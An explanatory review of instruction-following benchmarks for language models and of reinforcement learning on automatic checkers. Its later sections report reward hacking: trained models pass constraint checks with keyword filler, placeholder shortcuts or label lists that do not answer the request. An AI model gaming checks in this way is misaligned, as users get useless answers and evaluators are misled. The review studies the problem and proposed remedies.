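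A higher IFEval score didn't always come with a higher IFBench score. Pyatkin and colleagues trained both a base model, which had only learned to continue text, and a version that already answered users' requests in each of three model families. They had the base models reason before answering.

| Model family | Starting point | IFEval after training | IFBench after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 88.2% | 54.1% |
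| Llama 3.1 8B | Tülu 3 | 92.2% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | base | 87.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | instruct | 89.1% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 | base | 70.4% | 46.6% |
| OLMo 2 | instruct | 74.5% | 44.6% |

In every family, the model with the higher IFEval score had the lower IFBench score. Pyatkin and colleagues attribute this to the reasoning, which is plausible, but the starting points also differed.

The same problem appears in a comparison of reinforcement learning with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses instead of a numerical reward. With the same prompts and starting model, reinforcement learning scored 89.65% on IFEval and DPO scored 79.67%. On IFBench the scores were 30.6% and 29.3%. Reinforcement learning therefore led by ten points on constraints the models had been trained on, but its lead on unfamiliar constraints was only about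 one point, well within sampling error.

Even a familiar type of constraint can be harder to follow with unfamiliar numbers. In one experiment, the training prompts used different numbers from the test. For "at most N sentences", for example, N was 20 to 40 in training and 1 to 20 in the test. Models trained this way consistently scored lower on IFEval than models trained on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's worked as well as training on the test's range alone, and often better. A limit of 40 sentences gives a model little practice at being brief, so the lower scores may partly result from easier training. In any case, a developer who wants a model to handle any word limit should train it on a wide range of limits.

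The form of the training conversations also affected scores. Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 45.9% on ordinary IFBench prompts after training on single prompts, but 34.7% after training on the rewriting task. Training on a mixture of the two gave 54.8%.

### Why models score lower on IFBench

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models "overfit" to IFEval's constraint types, meaning that they learned those types rather than a general skill. Models may also have seen IFEval's prompts in training, or IFBench may be harder. IFBench changed the requests, the constraint types and the difficulty at once, so we can't tell which of these explanations are correct from the gap between the two tests' scores alone.

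The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores is probably due in large part to difficulty. GPT-4 wrote its IFEval responses in November 2023, around the time Google published the test, so OpenAI had little chance to train it on IFEval. It passed 76.9% of the prompts. GPT-4.1, a later and stronger model, scored below 50% on IFBench when that test was new. Practice on the test can't explain either score, so the gap of more than 26 points seems to come mostly from the constraints themselves. Part of IFBench's difficulty is unfamiliarity, since GPT-4 had presumably seen many word limits and requests for JSON in its ordinary training but far fewer requests for every fifth word in French.

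Leaked prompts are a weaker explanation. Unlike a mathematics question, an IFEval prompt has no single correct answer to memorise. If models relied on remembering the prompts, rewording them should also lower the average score, but the one comparison in *RAIN-Merging* showed no drop. That comparison covered few models, so some leakage is still possible.

Some evidence of overfitting is direct, though it doesn't show how much of the IFBench gap overfitting explains. Pyatkin and colleagues note that the technical report for Nemotron-4 340B describes generating training data from IFEval's own list of constraints. *FIREBENCH* (Zhang, Bei and colleagues, 2026), a test of business tasks, offers a cleaner comparison. Models often learn to put a final answer in `\boxed{}`, a command from the typesetting language LaTeX. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3 235B Instruct followed this format 100% of the time, but when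 the prompt asked for `\boxed[]` instead, they succeeded only 53% and 73% of the time. Square brackets are no harder to type than curly ones, so the difference must come from the models' habit of using curly ones.

### Constraints that go against a model's habits

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) tests models on instructions that reverse the habits training usually instils, such as tidy formatting and correct answers. It has 1,012 questions of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. One question asks for ten pieces of advice on building a good physique, without a list or separate paragraphs. Another asks for three sentences, with one typing error in the first, two in the second and three in the third. A third gives ten easy questions and tells the model to get exactly five right.

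LLM judges grade the responses. Their agreement with human verdicts in validation rose from 88% to 98% after the researchers chose the best judge and grading prompt for each type.

The best English score on *Inverse IFEval* was 75.66, from o3 with high reasoning effort. Some models that did well on IFEval did badly on this test. Qwen3-235B Instruct, for example, fell from fifth on IFEval to fifteenth on *Inverse IFEval*. Its English score was 40.28, compared with 54.22 for the version that reasons before answering. Reasoning may help a model notice that its usual response would break the instruction.

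Habit doesn't explain everything, however. Qwen3-235B Instruct scored 85.37 on writing code without comments, which also goes against common training practice, but 21.72 on unusual formatting and 21.86 on deliberately wrong answers. The eight types also measure different things. In one, the model gets multiple-choice questions with no correct option and is marked on whether it says so, although the prompt never asks it to. Saying so is useful, but it isn't compliance with a stated constraint. Several models lost most of their marks on this type, including Claude 4 Sonnet, which scored 21.48 on it and 64.00 overall.

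*Inverse IFEval* compares its instructions to IQ test puzzles, which are also unlike daily life, and doesn't claim that the instructions are useful in practice. The comparison is a reasonable defence only if the scores predict how models handle the unusual requests people really make, and the study doesn't test this.

### Business tasks

FireBench is closer to practical use because its 2,470 samples are based on how companies use models through an API, the interface that lets software call a model. Zhang and colleagues ran 11 models on it.

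| Category | Samples | What the model must do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | 1,300 | Answer questions or solve coding problems in a set format | 39.9–86.9% |
| Ordered responses | 200 | Ask a customer for 10 to 15 details, one at a time and in order | 47.8–76.3% |
| Ranking | 200 | Sort a table and copy out the top rows exactly | 8.5–93.0% |
| Overconfidence | 370 | Decline questions it can't answer | 32.8–86.0% |
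| Required content | 200 | Include everything on a list of requirements | 70.5–94.5% |
| Forbidden content | 200 | Avoid everything on a list of prohibitions | 74.5–94.5% |

The overall score is the average of the six categories. DeepSeek V3.1 came first with 74.0%, followed by GPT-5.1 with reasoning at 72.7%. These models are now about a year old or more, and newer ones would very likely score higher.

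The scores will probably go out of date sooner than the variation between categories. GPT-4.1 was the best model at output formats but scored only 32.5% on ranking. GPT-5.1 scored 93.0% on ranking with reasoning and 16.0% without it. A company can't assume that a model with a good format score will also follow a procedure in the right order.

Some of these categories test more than instruction following. A model that copies out the wrong rows may have interpreted the instruction correctly but sorted badly, and a model that answers when it should decline may have overestimated what it can answer. In the two content categories, GPT-4.1 graded every response, including its own, and ranked first in one and tied for first in the other. Those rankings may be accurate, but grades from a different judge would have been more convincing.

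### Real prompts

IFBench takes requests from real users and adds constraints that those users did not write. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that these constraints can seem contrived, and that many of the constraints users write themselves are not easy to check. *WildIFEval* (Lior, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) examines real users' instructions, and Pyatkin and colleagues cite it for the point that constraints are a natural part of people's prompts.

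Tsymboi and colleagues took both the requests and the constraints from real use. Their in-house test has 1,000 prompts from T-Tech's internal traffic and about 1,800 automatically written checkers that passed screening. Compared with IFEval, many more of the constraints concern JSON: which fields it must contain, what types, ranges and lengths those fields allow, and whether text may appear outside the JSON. The table compares the results with those on a public Russian version of IFEval.

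| Model | Public Russian IFEval | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 0.770 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 0.774 | 0.79 |
| T-Pro 2.0, reasoning off | 0.693 | 0.54 |
| T-Pro 2.0, reasoning on | 0.687 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 0.803 | 0.83 |
| T-Pro 2.1, public version | 0.807 | 0.83 |
| T-Pro 2.1, internal version | 0.799 | 0.85 |

Public scores were a fair guide to the models' broad order on the in-house test. The three models with the highest public scores also had the highest in-house scores, and T-Pro 2.0 was last on both. But public scores did not reflect the effect of reasoning. Switching it on changed Qwen3-32B's public score by less than half a point and its in-house score by 12 points. With reasoning on, T-Pro 2.0 gained nine points in-house and none on the public test.

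The results also suggest that training on invented constraints can help with real ones. T-Pro 2.1 is based on Qwen3-32B and doesn't reason before answering. To train it to follow instructions, Tsymboi and colleagues wrote 54 constraints by hand and had language models expand them into 43,000. The public version was trained without internal company data, but it still beat Qwen3-32B with reasoning off by 16 points on the in-house test and by less than four on the public one.

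That is encouraging, but the two sets of constraints are not fully independent, because Tsymboi and colleagues used versions of the same method, AutoIF, to write the training constraints and to build the in-house checkers. The in-house test also leaves out the two thirds of sampled prompts for which the method produced no reliable checker, so it is unknown how well the training carried over to them.

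### Long conversations

A user may give an instruction once, such as "respond in bullet points", and expect the model to follow it for the rest of the conversation. IFEval doesn't test this, since each of its prompts gets a single response. ComplexIF does, and Xu and colleagues ran seven open models on both ComplexIF and IFBench. Each model's ComplexIF score was only 46% to 67% of its whole-prompt rate on IFBench. The two benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 means an identical order. So for these seven models, IFBench predicted fairly well which models would do better in a conversation, but not how often they would succeed.

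Conversation length made no difference in ComplexIF, but its conversations had at most ten user messages. *We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested conversations of up to 50 turns, where a turn is one user message and one reply. Its test, VerIFY, has 28 instructions, such as starting each reply with a given word or never using the letter "y". The researchers filled the conversation with ready-made questions and answers and scored only the model's last reply. Half of the final prompts make the instruction awkward to follow, for instance by asking for a song when every reply must be in bullet points.

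The models usually followed the instruction when Robinette and colleagues edited the earlier replies in the conversation to follow it, but compliance dropped sharply when the edited replies broke it. The two smaller models followed the pattern in the earlier replies even when the conversation contained no instruction.

In another experiment, all the ready-made replies complied except one, five turns before the end, and the model wrote the replies after that. These are the shares of final replies that complied:

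| Model and treatment | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 55.0% | 57.5% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 73.9% | 33.6% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, with a reminder after each lapse | 78.9% | 77.5% | 76.4% |

The larger model's average compliance fell by more than half as the conversation grew, while the smaller model's didn't decline. Gemma 2 27B's compliance with instructions about style fell from 83.9% at 10 turns to 1.5% at 50, but its compliance with the other instructions fell only from 65.3% to 58.0%. Most of the other instructions ban particular words or letters, and a reply can leave out the word "green" even if the ban had no effect on it.

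These results are weak evidence about how often current models lapse, because they come from old models and from conversations mostly written by someone else. They do show that one lapse can lead to others, and that repeating the instruction, which adds about 30 tokens each time, largely prevents this.

The evidence from newer tests is less certain. SEQUOR found a decline of more than 11% over 50 turns with one constraint, but according to *Instruction Capacity*, SEQUOR's LLM judge wrongly rejects 11.5% of correct answers. A constant error rate would lower scores at every conversation length, so it couldn't produce a decline by itself. But if the judge makes more mistakes as conversations get longer, those mistakes could explain part of the decline, and no one can check this from the published data.

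### When a narrow test is enough

Poor generalisation doesn't matter to everyone. If a company's software looks for an answer inside `\boxed{}`, the company needs to know GPT-4.1's score on that format, which is 100%. The model's 53% with square brackets is irrelevant unless somebody changes the software. In this kind of use, the format error itself is the problem, and a narrow test measures it directly.

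IFEval has some value even for models that have trained on its constraint types. Such a model may have learned nothing general about following instructions, but it has learned to keep to word limits, write valid JSON and end with a required phrase, and some users need that. Overfitting makes the score misleading only when someone reads it as a measure of how well the model will follow other constraints.

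A narrow test has to match how the model will be used, including the real prompts, the required format and the usual length of a conversation. A company that chose a mode for Qwen3-32B by its public Russian IFEval score would have seen almost no reason to pay for reasoning. On prompts like T-Tech's, the model would have scored 12 points lower without reasoning.

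## Can a response pass every check and still fail the user?

One IFBench prompt shows the model a short Python function and asks what the function does. The response must not repeat any word more than five times. Yoon and colleagues print a small model's one-word response, "config", which passes the check but doesn't explain the function.

### Four outcomes

A response can meet its constraints or break them, and it can answer the request well or badly. For the prompt about the Python function, the four combinations could look like this:

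| | Answers the request well | Answers it badly |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the check | Three sentences on what the function builds and how | "config" |
| Fails the check | A clear explanation that uses "the" six times | "config" written six times |

The two responses in the top row are real. GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as an LLM judge, gave the three sentences 7 out of 10 and "config" 1 out of 10.

A person who wanted to understand the function would probably be happy with the explanation that uses "the" six times, even though it fails a check. In an automated system, a failed check can also trigger a second attempt. The response "config" passes every check, so the mistake may go unnoticed until someone reads it.

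Unlike with a faulty checker, the response here does meet the constraint, and the checker is right to pass it. Even a perfect checker would pass "config", just as the Raymond prompt's checks would pass the gardening text, because no checker takes the request into account. A pass rate counts both cells of the top row, so a rate of 90% is compatible with 90% good answers or with none.

### Frontier models with and without a constraint

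Yoon and colleagues measured how often this happens by running current frontier models on IFBench and scoring each response twice. The checkers gave the loose whole-prompt pass rate, and the quality score was the average of 1-to-10 ratings from three LLM judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro). The researchers also gave the models the same requests without the constraints, to measure how well each model could answer without them.

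Models with higher pass rates tended to have lower response quality. Every model in the comparison scored highly without the constraints, so this wasn't because some were weaker at the requests themselves. Quality fell for every model when the constraint was added, and it fell most for the models with the highest pass rates.

In the most striking example, DeepSeek V4 Pro was given a request alone and wrote a substantive explanation, which the judges rated 9.33. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passes because it contains five numbers, but the judges rated it 2.00. These ratings are for single responses, so they show how bad a passing response can be but don't measure how DeepSeek V4 Pro does on average.

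### Hard constraints and strict judges

The comparison with and without constraints is fair because the model and the request stay the same. It shows that adding IFBench's constraints lowers the judges' ratings, but not that the models could have done better.

Some constraints make a good answer almost impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word more than once. The recipe can mention "eggs" in the ingredient list or in the instructions, but not both, so a model has to choose between a usable recipe and one that follows the constraint. Pyatkin and colleagues say that many models prioritize the recipe, while models trained on checkers tend to prioritize the constraint.

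DeepSeek V4 Pro, by contrast, could have kept most of its explanation, because a requirement for exactly five numbers doesn't restrict the other words. The same is true of "config", since an earlier version of that small model passed the same check with the three-sentence explanation.

The trend across models is harder to interpret. Suppose every model's answers would score 9 without a constraint, and obeying the constraint always lowers the score by four points. A model that obeys 80% of the time would average 5.8, and one that obeys 40% of the time would average 7.4. The more obedient model would look worse only because it obeys more often. Hard constraints alone could therefore produce the trend that Yoon and colleagues found, even if no model ever neglected a request.

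Yoon and colleagues suspect that training on checkers is the cause. Comparing a handful of models can't establish that, because the models differ in many other ways. The researchers' own training experiments are better evidence. Quality fell by 1.26 points on average even on prompts that the small models had passed both before and after training. On those prompts, at least, the models could already comply with a better answer before training.

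The judges may also have scored compliant responses too low. Their instructions list depth, or how thoroughly a response covers the topic, as a criterion, which favours longer answers. Using judges from three companies doesn't remove this bias, because all three had the same instructions. Yoon and colleagues also define quality as how well a response answers the request without the constraint, so the judges probably weren't given the constraint. If so, a recipe written without repeating a word would have looked like bad writing. These biases could account for part of a small decline, but hardly for a fall from 9.33 to 2.00.

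### Constraints and correct answers

Mathematics problems largely avoid the question of a judge's taste, because each has a known answer. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, introduced MathIF, which adds constraints to problems that range from primary-school arithmetic to competition mathematics. It has 420 prompts, a third each with one, two and three constraints. The constraints resemble IFEval's: avoid commas, write fewer than 500 words, answer only in Chinese, end with a set phrase. Fu and colleagues tested 23 open reasoning models and recorded whether each response met its constraints and whether its final answer was right. They also ran the same problems without constraints. These are five of the results:

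| Model | Met all constraints | Correct, without constraints | Correct, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7% | 71.4% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8% | 72.6% | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 41.4% | 71.2% | 54.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.1% | 59.8% | 36.4% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5% | 65.5% | 67.6% |

Correctness fell for 21 of the 23 models, by between 1 and 23 points. On 420 prompts, chance could explain a drop of two or three points, but not one of 17 or 23. Models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning generally had the largest drops.

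Qwen3-14B complied most often and lost 7 points, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied with only 22% of prompts and lost 23, so compliance alone can't explain the drop. Some models seem to have done worse just because the constraints were in the prompt. Marking may also explain part of the loss, because the final answer had to match the reference exactly, and a response in Chinese or all in lowercase may be harder to match.

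Fu and colleagues also argue that models often sacrifice one goal for the other. In the four models they examined, responses that were both correct and compliant were rarer than responses that were only correct or only compliant. But low success rates alone can produce this pattern. If correctness and compliance were unrelated in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 8% of its responses would be both, 28% only correct and 14% only compliant.

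In a later experiment, Wei and colleagues ran the base version of Qwen3-8B 16 times on each of 290 MathIF prompts. Of its responses, 35.9% were correct, 25.0% were compliant, and 9.4% were both. If correctness and compliance were unrelated, 9.0% would be both. The overlap was also within 1.5 percentage points of chance for two further-trained versions of the model, and for all three versions on a similar test called ReasonIF.

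That is evidence against a strong trade-off, but a mild one is still possible. Fu and colleagues found that models followed constraints more often on the easiest problems, which they also solve more often. This should make compliance and correctness occur together more often than chance would predict. They didn't, so there may be a slight trade-off between them on problems of equal difficulty.

Fu and colleagues also tested repeating the constraints at the end of the model's reasoning, just before the final answer. Qwen3-32B met all its constraints on 59.3% of prompts, up from 43.8%, but its correctness fell from 70.0% to 63.8%. Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B's correctness fell from 51.9% to 30.0%, and its compliance barely improved. The method also inserts the word "Wait" and makes the model reason for longer, so the repeated constraints may not be the only cause of these changes.

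### The dispute over JSON and reasoning

Researchers have argued since 2024 about whether one common constraint, a required data format, makes models reason worse. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the dispute by comparing ordinary text with answers in JSON and two similar formats on arithmetic problems, letter puzzles and a task of tracking swapped objects. Accuracy generally fell when models had to use a format, and it tended to fall further with stricter methods. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from 49 diseases, a strict format sometimes helped, perhaps because it kept the model from giving an answer outside the list.

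The order of the fields caused at least part of the harm. On the letter puzzle, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode, which forces the output to be valid JSON, always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field. A model writes its output in order, so it had to give an answer before writing any reasoning.

In November 2024, .txt, a company that builds software for structured output, published a reply, Kurt's *Say What You Mean*. Kurt pointed out that the study had used different prompts for text and for JSON, and that one of the JSON prompts told the model to "use the tool" without naming a tool or mentioning JSON. He reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, and JSON came out slightly ahead on each: 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%. The letter puzzle has only 150 questions, so its four-point lead is six answers. The rerun is good evidence that the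 original drop was largely avoidable, but weak evidence that JSON improves reasoning. The company also has an interest in the result.

Castillo (2024) independently reran the tests in *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini’s structured outputs* and found that Google's software sorted the fields alphabetically, which again put "answer" before "reasoning". After Castillo renamed "answer" to "solution" so that it came after "reasoning", Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 93.0% on the arithmetic problems with an enforced format, whereas Tam and colleagues had recorded 47.8%. The model did as well when the prompt merely asked for JSON as it did with free text, but it did worse in five of six comparisons when the software enforced the format. On the swapped objects, enforcement lowered its score from 97.2% to 86.2%.

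Later studies used newer models and separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested six open models and found that asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Three recent commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format. The open models avoided most of the loss when they answered freely and then converted the answer to the format.

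In the same study, Qwen3-32B's writing quality score fell from 56.7% to 49.9% when the model had to write in LaTeX. The drop was about the same when the judge saw the text without the LaTeX commands, so the writing itself had become worse.

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) seems to contradict the finding about Claude Haiku 4.5. On hard mathematics problems, Haiku scored 88.7% in free text and 52.5% in JSON, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in both. Fan's JSON format was unusually demanding, with separate fields for the known values, the approach and a check of each step. Much of Haiku's drop came from responses that hit the length limit before finishing. The two results can both be right if a simple format lowers Haiku's score only a little and an elaborate one makes its responses too long to finish.

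Length limits don't explain everything, though. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points in the same comparison, even with four times the space and no unfinished responses. When Fan forced it to reply through a function call, it wrote no reasoning before its answer, and its score fell from 60% to 10%. The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.7, dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition problems, a net loss of seven out of 133, so chance may have contributed.

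The most recent contribution includes a proof that enforcing a format does no harm under certain conditions. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, assume that the prompt, the required format and the model's reasoning stay the same, and that the format allows the correct answer. The software blocks invalid continuations while the model writes its final answer. If P is the probability of the correct answer without blocking, its probability with blocking is:

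P(correct, with blocking) = P / Z

Here Z is the probability that the model would have chosen a permitted continuation at each step on the way to the correct answer. Z can't exceed 1, so the result can't be lower than P. For example, suppose the answer is a single token, and the model would give the right answer in valid form 60% of the time, a wrong answer in valid form 20% of the time, and invalid output the remaining 20%. Blocking the invalid output raises the chance of a correct answer from 60% to 60/80, or 75%.

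The proof is sound, but it counts a right answer in the wrong format as wrong, so its conclusion is about answers that are both correct and usable. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) also counts right answers in broken formats. When small models were forced to give only an answer in valid JSON, the share of valid output rose from 61.5% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share that was both correct and valid hardly changed, going from about 12% to 11%. The main change was in how the models failed, with well-formed but wrong output rising from 49.5% to 88.9% of responses.

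### In defence of checking only the constraints

A test that ignores response quality can still measure something users need. Pyatkin and colleagues argue that a useful response has to match everything the user specified, not just the general topic. If the checkers are right and users mean their constraints strictly, the pass rate is an upper limit on how often a model fully satisfies users, however well it writes. A model that passes 70% of prompts can't have fully satisfied users on more than 70% of them.

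The tests' creators were also fairly open about what they left out. Zhou and colleagues limited IFEval to verifiable instructions and never presented a pass as proof of a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues described the conflict between request and constraint in the paper that introduced IFBench. The criticism applies more to people who treat a pass rate as a measure of a model's whole instruction-following ability, although a name like "Instruction-Following Evaluation" does suggest that interpretation.

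The pass rate is a poor way to choose between models because it is only an upper limit on how often a model gives a good, compliant answer. Suppose model A passes 80% of prompts but answers half of those well, while model B passes 60% and answers 90% of those well. Model A has the higher pass rate, but it gives a good, compliant answer to 40% of prompts, compared with 54% for model B.

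## What happens when models are trained to raise the pass rate?

When developers use checkers to set the reward in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), compliance usually rises a lot. But the answers tend to get worse unless the reward also depends on how well they fulfill the request.

### From verdicts to rewards

The reward that Yoon and colleagues describe, the share of constraints a response meets, is one of several in use. Pyatkin and colleagues write a more general version for n constraints:

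reward = v₁m₁w₁ + … + vₙmₙwₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 if it doesn't. The multiplier mᵢ and the weight wᵢ let a developer make some constraints count more than others. If each product mᵢwᵢ is 1/n, the reward is again the share of constraints met. Other developers reward only full compliance. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute's report on its OLMo 3 models, a response gets a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint and 0 otherwise. Under that rule, the 280-word summary of Raymond's life would get 0 instead of 2/3.

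The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write several responses to each prompt, 8 or 16 in these studies, then subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Training makes responses above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the responses earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

Suppose a model writes four responses to the Raymond prompt. Three are accurate summaries with a stray comma, so each earns two thirds. The fourth is 300 words of repeated filler with three highlights and no commas, and it earns 1. The average is 0.75, so the summaries score 0.08 below average and the filler 0.25 above. Training then makes the filler more likely and the summaries less likely, although every verdict was correct. This is reward hacking, in which the reward goes up without serving its purpose.

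Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the reward leaves out. For a request x, constraints c and response y:

p(y | x, c) = p(c | x, y) × p(y | x) / p(c | x)

The checkers measure the first factor, the probability that the response meets the constraints. The reward leaves out the second factor, which is how likely the response is given the request alone. The denominator is the same for every response, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

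The same weakness appears outside instruction following. In the logic puzzles of *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), a model must find a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the checker tests only whether the output gives each train the right label. Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and OLMo 3, listed each train with its label instead of stating a rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which had no such training, did not do this.

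### What happens to the answers

Pyatkin and colleagues raised their Tülu model's IFBench score by 19.1 points, but the same training lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5 to 21.3. AlpacaEval 2 uses an LLM judge to compare a model's answers to general requests with those of a reference model. The researchers describe the harm as slight, which seems to understate a loss of more than a third. Scores on school mathematics (84.3 to 83.2) and general knowledge (68.7 to 66.4) fell much less, so the damage was mainly to open-ended answers.

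They also give an extreme example. The model was asked how far a flower shop should cut its price to maximise profit. Its response also had to include at least 972 words, six highlighted sections and five keywords, one of them at least five times. The correct answer is a cut of 19.6 yuan per pot, but the model repeatedly wrote the five keywords in bold and never attempted the calculation.

Yoon and colleagues measured the effect of this training in five set-ups: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. They trained on 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each and tested on IFBench. The average whole-prompt pass rate rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell in all five set-ups, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

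Quality fell most, by 2.05 points on average, on prompts that a model failed before training and passed afterwards. One such prompt asks for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, in a list that uses "!?!?" instead of bullet points. Before training, the model defined all four but left out the marks, so it failed, though its quality score was 5. After training, it wrote only the four names with "!?!?" before each, which passed with a quality score of 1.

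Compliance rose most and quality fell most for constraints on individual words, the hardest type for these models. Responses to prompts with these constraints also became much shorter.

GPT-5.6 Sol may score short answers too low, but a second study with a different judge found the same thing. Wei and colleagues used DeepSeek V4 Pro to identify shortcuts, such as placeholder text or a very brief templated reply, at different stages of similar training. The share of shortcut responses rose from 4.5% to 40.1%. In a separate audit of responses that passed the checkers at the end of training, 73.5% were shortcuts.

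### The OLMo 3 models

Those experiments trained on constraints alone, but developers usually mix them with other tasks. In OLMo 3's reinforcement learning stage, constraint prompts made up 29% of the data for the reasoning ("Think") models and 22% for the Instruct models. The rest was mathematics, code and general chat, and an LLM judge scored the chat responses.

Even so, Yoon and colleagues found higher compliance and lower quality after this stage in all three pairs of OLMo 3 models they compared. The first model in each pair had finished DPO, and the second had also gone through RLVR. The developers' own figures in *Olmo 3* mostly agree:

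| Model | IFBench: before RLVR | IFBench: after | AlpacaEval 2: before RLVR | AlpacaEval 2: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B Instruct | 29.3 | 32.3 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 7B Think | 28.3 | 41.6 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| 32B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.7 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B Think, 750 steps | 34.4 | 47.6 | 78.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B Think, 2,300 steps | 34.4 | 68.1 | 78.6 | 69.1 |

The last two rows are the same model at two points in its training. The extra training steps raised its IFBench score by 20 points and lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score by another five. Those steps covered all the tasks in the mixture, so the table can't show that training on the constraints caused the drop.

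A separate run gives more direct evidence. When the developers trained a 7B model on constraint prompts alone, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. With the full mixture, AlpacaEval stayed high and IFEval rose about as much. They credit the LLM judge's reward for keeping the chat responses well formed. That fits the 7B Think model, but the mixture evidently didn't fully protect the 32B models.

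### Adding a reward model

The remedy that Pyatkin and colleagues propose is a second opinion from a reward model, a model trained on preferences between responses to give each one a score for general quality. It works like this:

1. The checkers produce the usual reward, V.
2. If V is zero, the final reward is zero.
3. If V is positive, the reward model gives the response a score, S.
4. If S is above 7, roughly the reward model's average, the final reward is V + 1. Otherwise it is V − 0.5.

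If V is the share of constraints met, a list of keywords that met all four constraints in the flower shop prompt would score 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A proper solution that fell short of 972 words but met the other three would score 0.75 + 1 = 1.75, so answering the question now scores higher than perfect compliance without an answer.

| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
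| Checkers only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checkers and reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The reward model restored most of the lost AlpacaEval score, but the gain on IFBench shrank from 19.1 points to 4.5. Some of the 19.1-point gain had probably come from responses that met the constraints without properly answering the request.

*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule. A response earns a reward only if it passes the other checks and an LLM judge decides that it does what the user wanted. Qwen2.5-32B's IFEval score rose from 79.5% to 87.4% with this training, and its average on 12 general tests didn't change.

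### CALIF: a bonus for plausible answers

Yoon and colleagues designed CALIF as a remedy that needs no second model and uses the original model's own probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The average log probability of a response's tokens, ℓ, measures how expected the response is given the prompt. ℓ can't be above zero, and lower values mean a more surprising response.

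In one example, the user asks for an explanation of relativistic speed with an emoji after every sentence. The original model's answer had an ℓ of −1.25 when scored as a reply to the request alone, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 29%. After training on checkers only, the model wrote two sentences, and the second was "Every sentence ends with an emoji." That response had an ℓ of −5.05, which corresponds to a typical token probability of less than 1%.

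CALIF turns this into a reward in four steps:

1. Before training, the original model answers each prompt twice, once with the constraints and once without them.
2. It computes ℓ for both answers as replies to the request alone. The answer written with the constraints sets a lower limit, ℓ₀, and the other sets an upper limit, ℓ₁.
3. During training, the original model computes ℓ for each new response in the same way.
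4. The reward depends on where ℓ falls, with r as the share of constraints met:

```
ℓ below ℓ₀:             r
ℓ between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁:    r + 0.1 if r is above zero, otherwise 0
ℓ above ℓ₁:             0
```

If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, no response to that prompt can earn the bonus. Each prompt has at most five constraints, so each constraint is worth at least 0.2, and the bonus never makes up for missing one. The bonus mainly separates responses that meet the same number of constraints, which the checkers alone can't do.

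Without the upper limit, training can teach a model to repeat itself. Yoon and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a bonus that kept growing with the response's likelihood, and the share of distinct two-token sequences in its responses fell from 71% to 18%. Once a phrase has appeared several times, a language model assigns it a higher probability, so each repetition raises the response's average likelihood.

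| Qwen3-1.7B | Pass rate | Quality (1–10) | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Checkers only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Growing likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

Without the lower limit, the model went back to very short responses, and without the upper limit it drifted towards long ones. A penalty for moving away from the original model, which is a more familiar safeguard, didn't work as well. When the penalty was strong enough to bring quality back to 3.98, the pass rate was only 23.00%.

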